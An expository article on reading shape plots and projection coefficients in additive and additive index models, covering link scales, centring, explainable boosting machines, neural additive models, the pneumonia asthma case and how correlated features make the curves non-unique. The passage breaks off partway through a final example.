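# Reading shape plots and projection coefficients as explanations of a trained model

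## The models, their plots and the questions put to them

Shape plots and projection coefficients display the learned parts of two families of prediction model. A prediction model takes a set of features (a patient's age, a blood result, an applicant's debts) and returns a number, such as a price or a probability of death. An additive model has a curve for each feature and makes a prediction by adding up the heights of the curves. An additive index model also adds up curves, but the input to each curve is a weighted sum of several features, and the projection coefficients are the weights. Because every learned part is either a curve or a short list of weights, a person can print and inspect the whole model, which nobody can usefully do with a large neural network.

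This makes both families attractive wherever someone is accountable for a prediction. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) names healthcare, finance and criminal justice as fields where opaque models are hard to use. *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2018), written at the bank Wells Fargo, reports that banking regulators want the relation between inputs and output to agree with business knowledge. People use the plots to check a model, but they also read them as findings about patients or borrowers, which requires more evidence than the plots provide.

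Both families came out of statistics in the 1980s, in response to the same difficulty. The most direct way to predict an outcome without assuming a formula is to average the outcomes of similar past cases, but with many features there are hardly any similar cases. In *Projection Pursuit Regression*, Friedman and Stuetzle (1980, cited in later papers by its publication date of 1981) illustrated this with ten features spread evenly over their ranges. A neighbourhood that spans a tenth of each range holds about one ten-billionth of the data, and one that holds a tenth of the data has to span about 80% of each range. Their remedy was to smooth along one line at a time. The method searches for the weighted sum of features that best accounts for the outcome, fits a curve to it, subtracts that curve, and searches again. They also described a restricted version in which each curve takes a single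 feature, and remarked that its results are often easier to interpret. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, extended this one-feature version to yes-or-no outcomes and survival times, and gave the class its name, usually shortened to GAM.

### One curve per feature

An additive model has the form

link(E[y]) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fp(xp)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a case with features x1 to xp, and β0 is the intercept. Each f is a shape function, a learned function of one feature. Its graph, the shape plot, has the feature's value on the horizontal axis and the feature's contribution to the sum on the vertical axis. Ordinary linear regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line and the link function leaves E[y] unchanged.

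The link function is a fixed function that moves the expected outcome onto a scale where adding contributions makes sense. A model of prices can usually do without one. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, which has to stay between 0 and 1, but an unconstrained sum of curves could fall outside that range. The model therefore adds up contributions to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which can take any value. Hastie and Tibshirani gave this reason for using log-odds and a second one, that the prior risk in a population enters only as an additive constant on that scale. This suits medical work, where researchers often already know the overall risk and want to find out what modifies it.

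Suppose a hospital's model of the risk of death has an intercept of −2 and three features. For one patient the age curve stands at +0.8, the blood-pressure curve at −0.3 and the curve for a liver enzyme at +1.1. The sum is

−2 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 1.1 = −0.4

To get back to a probability one applies the inverse of the link, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum. With s = −0.4 this gives about 0.40. A patient for whom all three curves stood at zero would keep the bare −2, a probability of about 0.12. Adding on the log-odds scale amounts to multiplying the odds, so the enzyme's +1.1 makes the odds of death about three times what they would be with that curve at zero. (The machine-learning literature is loose with the vocabulary here. Agarwal and colleagues write of passing the sum through the link function, as do Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, and both mean the inverse.)

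The position of the zero line on a shape plot is a convention. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that one can add any constant to one curve and subtract it from another without changing any prediction. Software fixes the position by centring, which subtracts each curve's average over the training data and adds it to the intercept. After centring, a height of +0.8 for age means 0.8 more than age contributes on average across the training cases, not 0.8 more than for a newborn or a healthy person. The zero line therefore depends on who was in the data. If the same rising age curve is centred on an older group of patients, the whole curve moves down and the intercept goes up by the same amount.

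Most published plots show more than a single curve. Agarwal and colleagues fit a set of models and draw each model's curve as a semi-transparent line, which shows where the fits agree and where they diverge. They also shade the background by how much training data lies in each region. The shading matters because a large swing at the edge of a plot may be based on only a few cases. For a single prediction, Nori and colleagues show a bar chart of that case's contributions sorted by size, which is the hospital sum above in graphical form.

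### How the curves get their shape

The formula leaves open where the curves come from, and the main methods have different habits.

Hastie and Tibshirani used a procedure called backfitting. It takes one feature, subtracts the intercept and the current curves of all the other features from the outcome, and smooths what is left against the chosen feature. The result is the new curve for that feature. The procedure repeats this for each feature in turn and keeps cycling until the fit stops improving. Any smoothing method can be used.

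The common choice in statistics is now the spline, a flexible smooth curve whose coefficients are fitted under a penalty for wiggliness. In Wood's lecture slides, *Generalized Additive Models*, the fit minimises the squared error plus λ times the penalty. The larger λ is, the simpler the curve and the less closely it follows the data. The software picks λ by a statistical criterion such as generalized cross-validation.

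The explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of Microsoft's open-source package InterpretML, builds its curves from very small decision trees. In the original version, described by Nori and colleagues, every curve starts flat. The algorithm computes the residuals, which are the gaps between the outcomes and the current predictions. It fits a small tree to them using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of that tree to the first curve, recomputes the residuals and moves on to the second feature. It cycles through the features many times. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) formally defines each tree's training data as pairs of one feature's value and the current residual. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a feature add up to a single step-shaped curve, which the software stores as a lookup table. Nori and colleagues expected the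 tiny steps to make the order of the features irrelevant, and the cycling to reduce the effect of correlated features.

Current EBMs differ from that description in several ways. According to the package's reference page, InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the default tree has two leaves, the model adds 4% of each tree's output, and the final curves combine sixteen fits to different subsets of the data. Since February 2024, most steps have also been greedy, meaning that the algorithm picks the feature that looks most useful instead of the next one in turn. According to the same page, this change and a new smoothing stage may alter the learned graphs. A default EBM for regression also includes terms for pairs of features (nine pairs if there are ten features), so it is strictly additive only when the user switches the pairs off.

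A neural additive model has a separate small neural network for each feature. Each network takes one number and outputs one number, and all the networks are trained together by the usual gradient methods. Agarwal and colleagues used networks with either three hidden layers or a single wide layer of special units that make sharp jumps easier to learn. After training, they centred the curves on the training data as already described.

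The fitting method affects the shape of the plot. Splines tend to smooth out sudden changes, and trees produce steps even where the true relationship has none. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted intensive-care mortality data with both kinds of network unit, the special units gave visibly jumpier graphs with about the same accuracy. A kink in a plot can come from the data or from the fitting method, and a reader can't always tell which from the accuracy score.

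### Weighted sums and interaction

An additive model cannot represent an interaction, in which one feature's effect depends on the value of another, whatever curves it uses. The simplest example is the product y = x1·x2. Moving x1 from −1 to 1 raises y by 2 when x2 is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x2 is −1. In a sum f1(x1) + f2(x2), that move changes the total by f1(1) − f1(−1) whatever the value of x2, so no pair of curves can reproduce the product.

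An additive index model can. It has the form

f(x) = g1(b1·x) + g2(b2·x) + ... + gK(bK·x)

where x is the whole list of features and each b is a list of weights, one per feature. The expression b·x multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results. The weights in one b are the projection coefficients; together they form a direction in feature space. Each g is a ridge function, a one-variable curve applied to the weighted sum. If every b has a single non-zero weight, and no two share a feature, the model is simply an additive model again.

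Friedman and Stuetzle used the product to show how the extra freedom helps. Since

x1·x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

two ridge functions are enough, one for the sum of the features and one for their difference. They generated 200 noisy observations of a product and let the algorithm search. The first direction it found had weights of 0.71 and 0.70, practically the plain sum, with a U-shaped curve. The second was close to the difference, with the U upside down. Neither curve is "the interaction" by itself. A reader has to add the two together in the head, and even in this tidy case that takes some effort.

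The usual display has one row per ridge function. The left side shows the function's curve, with the weighted sum on the horizontal axis, and the right side shows the projection coefficients as a bar chart with one bar per feature. Vaughan and colleagues present the parts of their explainable neural network, a version of the additive index model, this way.

An example from Friedman and Stuetzle shows why a row's bar chart and curve need to be read together. They modelled the amount of suspended particles in the air at San Jose, California, from 213 observations of wind speed, temperature, sunshine and wind direction at two times of day. The strongest direction was roughly temperature minus wind speed, so the bar chart would have a bar up for temperature, a similar bar down for wind speed, and almost nothing elsewhere. The curve was about flat for low values and then climbed steeply in a straight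 line. The model therefore predicts dirty air on hot, still days. On a cool, windy day, extra warmth hardly raises the prediction, because the weighted sum lies on the flat part of the curve. Someone who looked only at the bars would miss this and conclude that a warmer day always gets a higher prediction.

The lengths of the bars depend on the units of the features, so a reader can compare them only if the features are on a common scale. Friedman and Stuetzle's were, because they had rescaled every feature to a median of zero and an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) of one, though they did this to avoid the problems that widely different scales can cause in the numerical search for directions. A bar's sign can be interpreted only together with the curve, because reversing all the signs in a row and mirroring its curve from left to right leaves every prediction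 unchanged.

Vaughan and colleagues note, drawing on earlier mathematical work, that an additive index model with enough ridge functions can approximate any function of the features as closely as one likes. Each new ridge function makes the model harder to read, because it adds another curve and another set of bars.

### Correlation and identifiability

Correlation is a property of the data. Two features are correlated when their values tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. Floor area and number of rooms are correlated across houses, whatever the houses sell for. Interaction, which is often confused with correlation, concerns how features bear on an outcome. The usual correlation coefficient measures only straight-line relations. A feature that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often has zero correlation with its own square, even though it determines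 the square completely. Additive models can fit a curved function of each feature, so concurvity matters more for them. Concurvity is the broader case in which functions of the other features can approximate a function of a given feature.

A component of a model is identifiable when the function, or the distribution of the data, leaves only one possibility for it. Curves usually fail to be identifiable because features are correlated. InterpretML's tutorial *EBM Internals* demonstrates how lookup tables produce predictions, and its example model is small enough to show this failure. The training data are three rows, each with a country and a number: Peru and 7 with outcome 450, Fiji and 8 with outcome 550, and Peru and 9 with outcome 350. The fitted EBM has an intercept of 450 and the contributions in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives an alternative that can be checked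 by hand.

| Feature value | Contribution in the fitted model | Contribution in an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fiji | +84.55 | 0 |
| Peru | −42.28 | 0 |
| Number below 7.5 | +42.28 | 0 |
| Number from 7.5 to 8.5 | +15.45 | +100 |
| Number above 8.5 | −57.72 | −100 |

Both columns give 450, 550 and 350, apart from rounding, and in both, each feature's contributions average zero over the three rows. Yet a reader of the fitted model would conclude that country makes a large difference, while a reader of the alternative would see a flat country plot and conclude that it makes none. The data cannot show which reader is right, because Fiji occurs only with the number 8 and the number 8 only with Fiji. The two models differ on cases the data do not contain. For Fiji with the number 7, the fitted model predicts about 577 and the alternative 450. Centring has removed the arbitrary constants, but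 the curves are still not unique.

Real features rarely overlap as perfectly as in this three-row example. When they are strongly but not perfectly correlated, one set of curves fits the data only slightly better than others, and a small change in the sample or the settings can produce a different set.

### Three questions about one curve

A sentence like "survival falls as the number of affected lymph nodes rises" can be a claim about what the model computes, about how the two are associated in the data, or about what would happen if somebody changed the number. Hastie and Tibshirani's own example is useful for separating these claims. They fitted an additive model to data on 306 women who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970. The model predicts survival for at least five years from age, year of operation and the number of armpit lymph nodes in which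 doctors had detected cancer, and its curve falls as the number of nodes rises.

In the model, raising the node count while keeping age and year the same lowers the log-odds of survival by the difference between two heights on the curve. In this sense, Agarwal and colleagues call shape plots an exact description of how their model computes a prediction. *Interpretability and Explainability*, a review by Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), quotes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's wording for the aim, "How does the model work?" With an additive model, readers can get the answer directly from its parts. For other kinds of models, people compute curves after training, most often partial dependence plots, which average the model's predictions as one feature takes each value in turn. These curves summarize the model but are not part of it.

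The curve alone does not establish that, in the data, women with more affected nodes survived less often than other patients of the same age and year. A flexible curve can follow noise, and the Fiji example shows that it can also take over an association that belongs to another feature. Hastie and Tibshirani had separate evidence. Their model with all three features accounted for 13% of the deviance, a measure of misfit, while the model without the nodes accounted for only 2%. That is fair evidence that the node count carries information that age and year do not. Vaughan and colleagues similarly distinguish explainability, an account of the mechanism the network uses, from recoverability, the ability to get back the process that generated the data. They concede that in practice the user will never know how far a given network achieves recoverability. Zhang and colleagues complain that papers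 often claim to have identified the shape functions and then assert that the real world matches them.

The fitted curve doesn't show whether a feature affects survival directly or only reflects something else that does. Suppose the surgeon had removed fewer nodes for examination. Doctors would have detected fewer affected nodes and the model would have predicted better survival, but the cancer would have been the same. The node count is useful for prediction because it reflects how far the disease has spread, yet it can change without any change in the disease. Marcinkevičs and Vogt list causal knowledge among the things people hope to get from interpretable models, and add that it usually requires solving the separate problem of finding causes in observational data. They also cite a case where reading the plots of additive models of pneumonia risk helped people find confounding in the hospital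 data, that is, an association between a feature and the outcome that arose from something else. The plots accurately showed what the model had learned, but it took people with medical knowledge to recognise that this was not a fact about the disease.

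## What the plots state exactly

In a purely additive model, the curves and the intercept are the whole prediction function. Anyone who has them can recompute any prediction by hand, as in the hospital example, which is why Agarwal and colleagues compare each small network in their model to a lookup table. The curves and intercept describe the model exactly, whereas an explanation of an opaque model may be only approximate. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to an opaque model's outputs around one case, and the simple model may misrepresent the opaque one.

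Exactness is the best argument for the plots, and it applies to more than single predictions. The difference between two heights on a curve is the effect, on the link scale, of moving the feature from one value to the other, and this effect is the same for every case. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of American credit scores, the curve for the share of the credit limit in use rises up to about 10% and then falls. So any applicant who uses 2% of the limit would score higher at 8%, whatever their other features. Establishing this for an unrestricted network would require checking every combination of the other features.

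The plots show how the model computes a prediction, but they do not explain why training produced those curves, as Agarwal and colleagues concede in their appendix. In the pneumonia model from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the risk curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Both jumps are certainly in the model. The first may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second may reflect doctors treating the very old differently, or it may be an artefact. The paper lists a real effect, overfitting, correlation, interaction and unmeasured variables as possible sources of such details, and does not decide among them. It also warns that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change some of the remaining curves.

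### Heights on the log-odds scale

A contribution of +0.8 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.2, but its effect on the probability depends on the contributions of the other features.

| Sum without the contribution | Probability without it | Probability with +0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| −2 | 12% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% |
| +3 | 95% | 98% |

A small contribution changes the probability p by about p(1−p) times the contribution. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

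A doctor who thinks in deaths per hundred patients will therefore see the same blood result go with 11 extra deaths per hundred in one group of patients and 19 in another, which the additive formula seems to rule out. The model has no interactions on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale every feature's effect depends on all the others. The plot shows only the log-odds scale, although both are valid.

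Even people who build these models can confuse odds with probability. Caruana and colleagues also modelled which patients return to hospital within 30 days, and describe one patient whose six largest contributions add up to just over 1.5 on the log-odds scale. This multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.5, but they write that these terms alone triple the odds. The probability rises by a factor closer to three, from the base rate of 9% to about 31%.

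The link also complicates removing a curve. Caruana and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues say that, because the curves are centred, one can set a curve to zero without biasing the predictions. This is true when the model has no link function. With log-odds, removing a curve preserves the average score but not, in general, the average probability. For example, if the intercept is −2 and a single curve contributes −2 for one patient and +2 for another, their probabilities are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Without the curve, both probabilities are 0.12. The discrepancy is small when the curve is nearly flat, but it would be sensible to refit the intercept after removing a strong one.

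### Thin data and long lists of curves

A curve has a height everywhere along its axis, even where there was no training data to fit. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model is an extreme case. The data set codes "not measured or assumed normal" as a rate of 0, and 91% of patients have that code. Risk is high for recorded rates of 10 to 30 and of 125 to 200, but the curve hardly varies between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. If a hospital entered a normal pulse of 80, the model would still return a contribution and the plot would show it correctly, but it would not be based on any patients with recorded rates near 80.

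Usually the data thin out more gradually. On the same model's age curve, risk drops above 100, and Caruana and colleagues doubt that the drop is real. Their error bars, which come from refitting the model on 100 resampled versions of the data, are wide enough between ages 90 and 106 to be consistent with a flat line.

The number of curves is a separate difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues claim that a full account of the model fits on one page only when the data have few inputs. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs, and a reader with some patience could get through them. The readmission model has 4,456. Their sum is still exact, but a person has to trust a computer to add them. Caruana and colleagues didn't try to display the whole model. They showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients, and acknowledged that six terms don't give a full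 explanation. The patient whose six terms all relate to cancer has a predicted readmission probability of 93%, about 4.9 above the base rate in log-odds. The six terms supply 1.5 of that, so more than two thirds comes from terms that aren't shown.

With long lists people turn to importance scores, which reduce each curve to one number. Zhang and colleagues give the score that Agarwal and colleagues proposed for neural additive models:

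importance of feature i = (1/N) · Σ | fi(xn,i) − mean of fi |

The sum runs over the N training cases, and xn,i is the value of feature i in case n. The score is the average distance of the curve from its mean, so a feature with a flat curve scores zero.

The importance score omits the direction of the effect, the shape of the curve and where in the feature's range the effect occurs. It also depends on who is in the data. Suppose a rare condition affects 1% of patients and raises the log-odds of death by 3, which multiplies the odds by 20. Its importance is 0.059. A trivial feature that raises the log-odds by 0.06 for half the patients and lowers them by 0.06 for the other half scores slightly higher, at 0.060. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative, the variance of the curve, which a related network called GAMI-Net uses. By that measure the rare condition is about 25 times as important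 as the trivial feature. Caruana and colleagues list other measures, such as the accuracy lost by removing a term or the term's largest contribution for any patient, and conclude that no single measure is correct. Ranking the terms for a single patient is mostly straightforward, because each term contributes one number and the numbers can be sorted.

### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for reading the curves comes from a project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana and colleagues recount. Several institutions were testing whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death before admission, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A clinical trial was planned. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks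 a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

The project was also trying a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes taking the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so these patients usually went straight into hospital and often into intensive care. People with asthma also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. On this account, good care had brought their death rate below that of other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have put asthma patients in danger.

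The team was fairly sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern, though nobody could inspect it to confirm this. They could have corrected for asthma, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because it might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

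Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model, with its ten pairwise terms, to one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.854 without the pairwise terms and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma term again showed lower risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The plots also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause and recommend investigating these terms before editing them.

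The case is good evidence that readable models help people find dangerous patterns, within limits. The rule learner first turned up the asthma pattern, and the plots later added the other two. People noticed each one because its direction was medically absurd, so they would probably have missed a curve that was wrong but looked plausible. The doctors attributed the patterns to better care, which is convincing, but Caruana and colleagues report no test of that explanation. If that explanation is right, the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without prompt care, so the expert can't estimate the height of a redrawn asthma curve from them and has to choose a number.

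Caruana adds that the learned curve is suitable for some purposes. An insurer setting money aside for future care wants to know who will survive under the treatment people actually get, and the asthma pattern improves that forecast. He also advises against dropping such a variable before training. Agarwal and colleagues give the same advice about race in a model of reoffending, because other features correlated with the dropped one are likely to take over its effect. They recommend keeping the feature during training and setting its curve to zero afterwards. This removes the unwanted effect only to the extent that training has put it into that one curve.

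### Proofs about single predictions

Because the prediction is a plain sum, we can also prove things about it. A rejected loan applicant might ask which facts in the file were enough to settle the decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of features sufficient if, with those features fixed at the applicant's values, changing the others within a chosen range cannot alter the classification. The full set of features is trivially sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set.

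For an ordinary neural network, this is infeasible at all but very small sizes. In the worst case, the number of sets to check grows exponentially with the number of features. Each check is also computationally hard and requires a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output.

Additivity helps because how far each feature can lower the score doesn't depend on the others. Suppose an applicant's score is 1.0 above the approval threshold, and four features could lower it by at most 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 within the allowed range. Each figure is the drop from the applicant's position on that feature's curve to the lowest point in range, and the worst case for several free features is the sum of their drops. Fixing only the first feature leaves a possible drop of 1.1, which is enough to reverse the decision, and fixing any other single feature leaves an even larger one. Fixing the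 first two leaves 0.5, which is not enough, so two is the minimum. Ranking the drops and fixing the largest first finds this minimum. A method that goes through the features in an arbitrary order and frees each one if it safely can might free the 0.9 feature first. It would then be unable to free any others and would end with three fixed features instead of two.

The remaining step is to find the lowest point of each small network. In the algorithm of Bassan and colleagues, the verifier narrows the bounds for each curve separately, and in parallel, until the ranking is clear. The algorithm then runs a binary search on the ranked list, so the number of checks on the whole model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The paper proves that the resulting set is sufficient and that no smaller sufficient set exists. On a breast cancer data set, the sets averaged 4 features and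 took 36 seconds, against about 17 features and over ten minutes for the arbitrary-order method. On home-loan applications, the new method averaged 5.6 features against 15.6 but took longer, 318 seconds against 146.

A plot of a neural additive model may not be an exact description of it. The model is the sum of its curves, but each drawn curve only joins a finite set of points, so a plot of a jagged curve can omit details that matter. In one experiment, Bassan and colleagues replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points per curve. The search took a few seconds, but only 31% of the resulting sets on credit data and 25% on the home-loan data were provably sufficient, because the sampling missed narrow dips between points. An explainable boosting machine avoids this problem, since its lookup tables list every step.

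How hard an explanation is to compute depends on both the kind of curve and the kind of question. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that smallest sufficient sets are quick to compute for spline curves, but that for neural curves over continuous features, even checking whether a given set is sufficient is intractable in the worst case. They also study Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds over all possible orders of revealing them. For an additive score with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its centred curve. If the model outputs only yes or no, exact Shapley values become intractable in general even for splines, because the thresholded output is no longer a sum of separate feature contributions.

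Interactions remove most of the advantage. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that once a model has terms for groups of features, even small groups of a fixed size, finding the smallest sufficient set is in the worst case as hard as for an unrestricted network. The drops can no longer be added together, because when two terms share a feature, the value that is worst for one may be best for the other, and the feature can take only one value at a time.

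They offer two ways around this. One is to treat each term as if it could take its own worst value independently of the others. The sets that pass this stricter test are still sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary. On nine data sets, with every pair of features included, the method was faster than two one-at-a-time searches on eight, though it found the smallest sets on only four. The other way is to limit which features interact, so that they fall into small separate groups, and merge all the terms within each group into one. The merged terms share no features, so their drops add up again, which restores the guarantee of a smallest set. The search still chooses individual features within each group. The sets were smaller than those of both rival methods on all nine data sets, and on the home-loan data they contained 21% of the features, against 55% and 62%. These guarantees cover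 only small changes around each case. Larger groups also require more computation. On data about bicycle hire, the method solved every case with terms of two or three features but had much more trouble finishing with terms of four.

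## Correlated features and curves that are not unique

Training data contain outcomes, which correspond to the sum of the curves, but not the separate contributions. A fit can therefore move part of one curve to another as long as the sum stays the same. If that part is a constant, the move is harmless and centring undoes it. In the three-row example with Peru and Fiji, the part that moved was not constant, so centring could not determine the individual curves.

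### Moving a shape from one curve to another

Suppose that some function h1 of the first feature is close, for every case in the data, to a sum of functions of the other features:

h1(x1) ≈ h2(x2) + ... + hp(xp)

This is concurvity, and Zhang and colleagues derive what follows from it. Take any number Δ, add Δ·h1 to the first curve, and subtract Δ·h2 from the second curve, Δ·h3 from the third and so on. The sum of the curves becomes

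[f1(x1) + Δ·h1(x1)] + [f2(x2) − Δ·h2(x2)] + ... + [fp(xp) − Δ·hp(xp)]

The new sum differs from the old sum by Δ·[h1(x1) − h2(x2) − ... − hp(xp)], which is close to zero throughout the data. Centring the curves doesn't make them unique, because one can centre the functions h too. A large enough Δ can turn a rising curve into a falling one.

In the simplest example, two features are always equal, x1 = x2, and the outcome is twice their common value. The models 2·x1 and 5·x1 − 3·x2 both fit perfectly. When both features are 0.4, the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. The plot for x2 is flat in the first model and slopes steeply down in the second. The models disagree only where x1 ≠ x2, which never occurs in the data. At the point (1, 0), the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 5, and other models that fit the data perfectly could predict any number there.

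Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, give a short proof of the exact case. They also point out that because the transfer doesn't change the predictions, the training error can settle even though the estimates of the separate effects have not. Someone who watches only the error therefore won't see that the plots are unreliable.

When the match is only approximate, the transfer makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. If two features x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, moving a slope of Δ from one to the other changes the predictions by Δ·(x1 − x2), whose mean square is 2(1−ρ)·Δ². Whether a fit can detect a change of that size depends on the amount of data. With straight-line effects, 1,000 cases and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard formula gives Δ a standard error of 0.07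 when ρ is 0.9, 0.22 when it is 0.99 and 0.71 when it is 0.999. So a simple model with plenty of data can still estimate the separate slopes fairly well when the correlation is 0.9. In simulations with images, Pfeuffer and colleagues also found that the estimated effects approached the true ones more slowly as the correlation rose, and not at all when it was perfect.

Flexible curves make the problem worse, partly because they can exploit relations that the correlation coefficient misses. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) constructed a case where x1 is standard normal, x2 is its absolute value and the outcome equals x2. The features have zero correlation, but a V-shaped curve of x1 can give the same values as a straight line in x2. A neural additive model used both, and the two contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

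Curves can also fail to be unique when the features are unrelated. If every training case has a different value of x1, a sufficiently jagged curve of x1 can match any function of x2 on those cases. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a version of this for a network layer with more learned features than there are cases. This is one reason to distrust very jagged fits on small data sets. Penalizing wiggliness limits the problem.

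Correlated features still have unique curves under some conditions. Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes (2026), in *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs*, study additive models whose features lie between 0 and 1 and may depend on one another. They assume that the joint density, which measures how concentrated cases are around each combination of values, has a positive minimum and a finite maximum over the whole range. The centred curves are then unique, and under some smoothness conditions their method recovers all of them with a total squared error of the same order as the prediction error. The assumption guarantees that with enough data some cases will lie near (1, 0), and these cases determine the choice between 2 and 5.

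This condition fails when two features are always equal, or when some combinations of values are impossible, such as a house with more bedrooms than rooms. The condition guarantees that the curves are unique, though they can also be unique without it. The guarantee weakens as the emptiest region of the data gets emptier, and with dozens of features most combinations of values are very rare.

### Two feature sets with nearly the same accuracy

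Zhang and colleagues show the effect in an artificial problem, taken from earlier work by Kovács, where the right answer is known. The data come from these equations:

- X1, X2 and X3 are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1
- X4 = X2³ + X3² + noise
- X5 = X3² + noise
- X6 = X2² + X4² + noise
- X7 = X1·X2 + noise
- Y = 2·X1² + X5³ + 2·sin(X6) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the features and 0.5 in the outcome Y. Only X1, X5 and X6 appear in the equation for Y. But X5 is nearly the square of X3, so X5³ is nearly X3⁶, and a curve of X3 can replace the curve of X5.

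Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on all seven features and on two sets of three, with five random seeds each. The errors are root mean squared errors on test data.

| Features in the model | Test error | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X1, X5, X6 | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X1, X3, X6 | 0.539 | 0.009 |

Because of the noise in Y, no model can have an expected mean squared error below 0.5, so all three are close to the best possible. The gap between the two small models is about the size of the variation between seeds. The equations imply that using X3 instead of X5 raises the lowest achievable error from 0.500 to about 0.5025. Detecting that increase would take a large test set.

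A reader of the first small model would report an effect of X5, and a reader of the second would report an effect of X3 with a different curve. The first report agrees better with the equation for Y. The second also has some basis, because X3 helps to produce X5, so changing X3 in this artificial world would change Y. The readers can't tell from test error which of these situations they are in.

### A penalty on correlated curves

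Siems and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity during training. Their regularizer, an extra term that training keeps small along with the prediction error, is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of two features:

R = (2 / (p(p−1))) · Σ over pairs i < j of | Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj)) |

With p features there are p(p−1)/2 pairs. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ·R, and a larger λ penalises correlation more strongly. The penalty applies to the heights of the curves rather than the raw features, so it also covers cases like the V-shaped curve above. It works only with models that can be trained by gradient methods, such as neural additive models.

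Non-constant contributions that are uncorrelated with each other cannot add up to a constant. Suppose they did. The sum would then have zero covariance with the first contribution, because a constant has zero covariance with anything. But that covariance equals the first contribution's variance, because all the other terms are zero. The first contribution would therefore have zero variance, which contradicts the assumption that it varies.

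In the simplest test, the outcome equals x1, and x2 has no effect of its own. Siems and colleagues trained 40 models for each setting. With independent features, the model was correct with or without the penalty. With identical features, the unpenalized model used both, while the penalized model used one or the other, with no preference. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalized model more often used x1, the correct feature. In the V-shaped example, the penalty reduced the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03.

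The penalty also worked well on NeuralProphet, a forecasting model that adds a daily curve to a weekly one. When each curve had 400 wave terms, the two contained rapid wiggles that cancelled each other out. The penalty separated the curves with only a small loss of accuracy.

The evidence from the seven-feature problem is more mixed. Siems and colleagues ran 20 models per method and reported importance scores for the best-fitting one. Without a penalty, X5, one of the three features in the equation for Y, ranked only fifth. The correlation penalty put the three correct features first, but X2, which isn't in the equation, scored 0.070 against 0.088 for X5. An L1 penalty, which shrinks whole curves towards zero, also put the correct three first and separated them most clearly, since the fourth-ranked feature scored only 0.009. But it hardly reduced the correlation between curves, leaving R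 at 0.21 compared with 0.22 for the unpenalized model.

Siems and colleagues also tested six real data sets and examined one in detail, the prices of Californian homes, with 60 random starts per setting. The penalty raised the average test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty and were nearly flat with it. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, barely changed. With the penalty, importance scores varied less from run to run, but those for latitude and longitude split into two clusters, one high and one low. Which of the two features carried most of their shared effect depended on the random start. Someone who trains a single model sees tidy plots and cannot tell that another run would have given most of that effect to the other feature.

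### Uncorrelated curves can still be misleading

Siems and colleagues prove that contributions with zero correlation cannot cancel, but this doesn't make the curves unique. Go back to two identical features, now spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an outcome of twice their value. Consider the curves

f1(x1) = x1 + 2|x1| − 1

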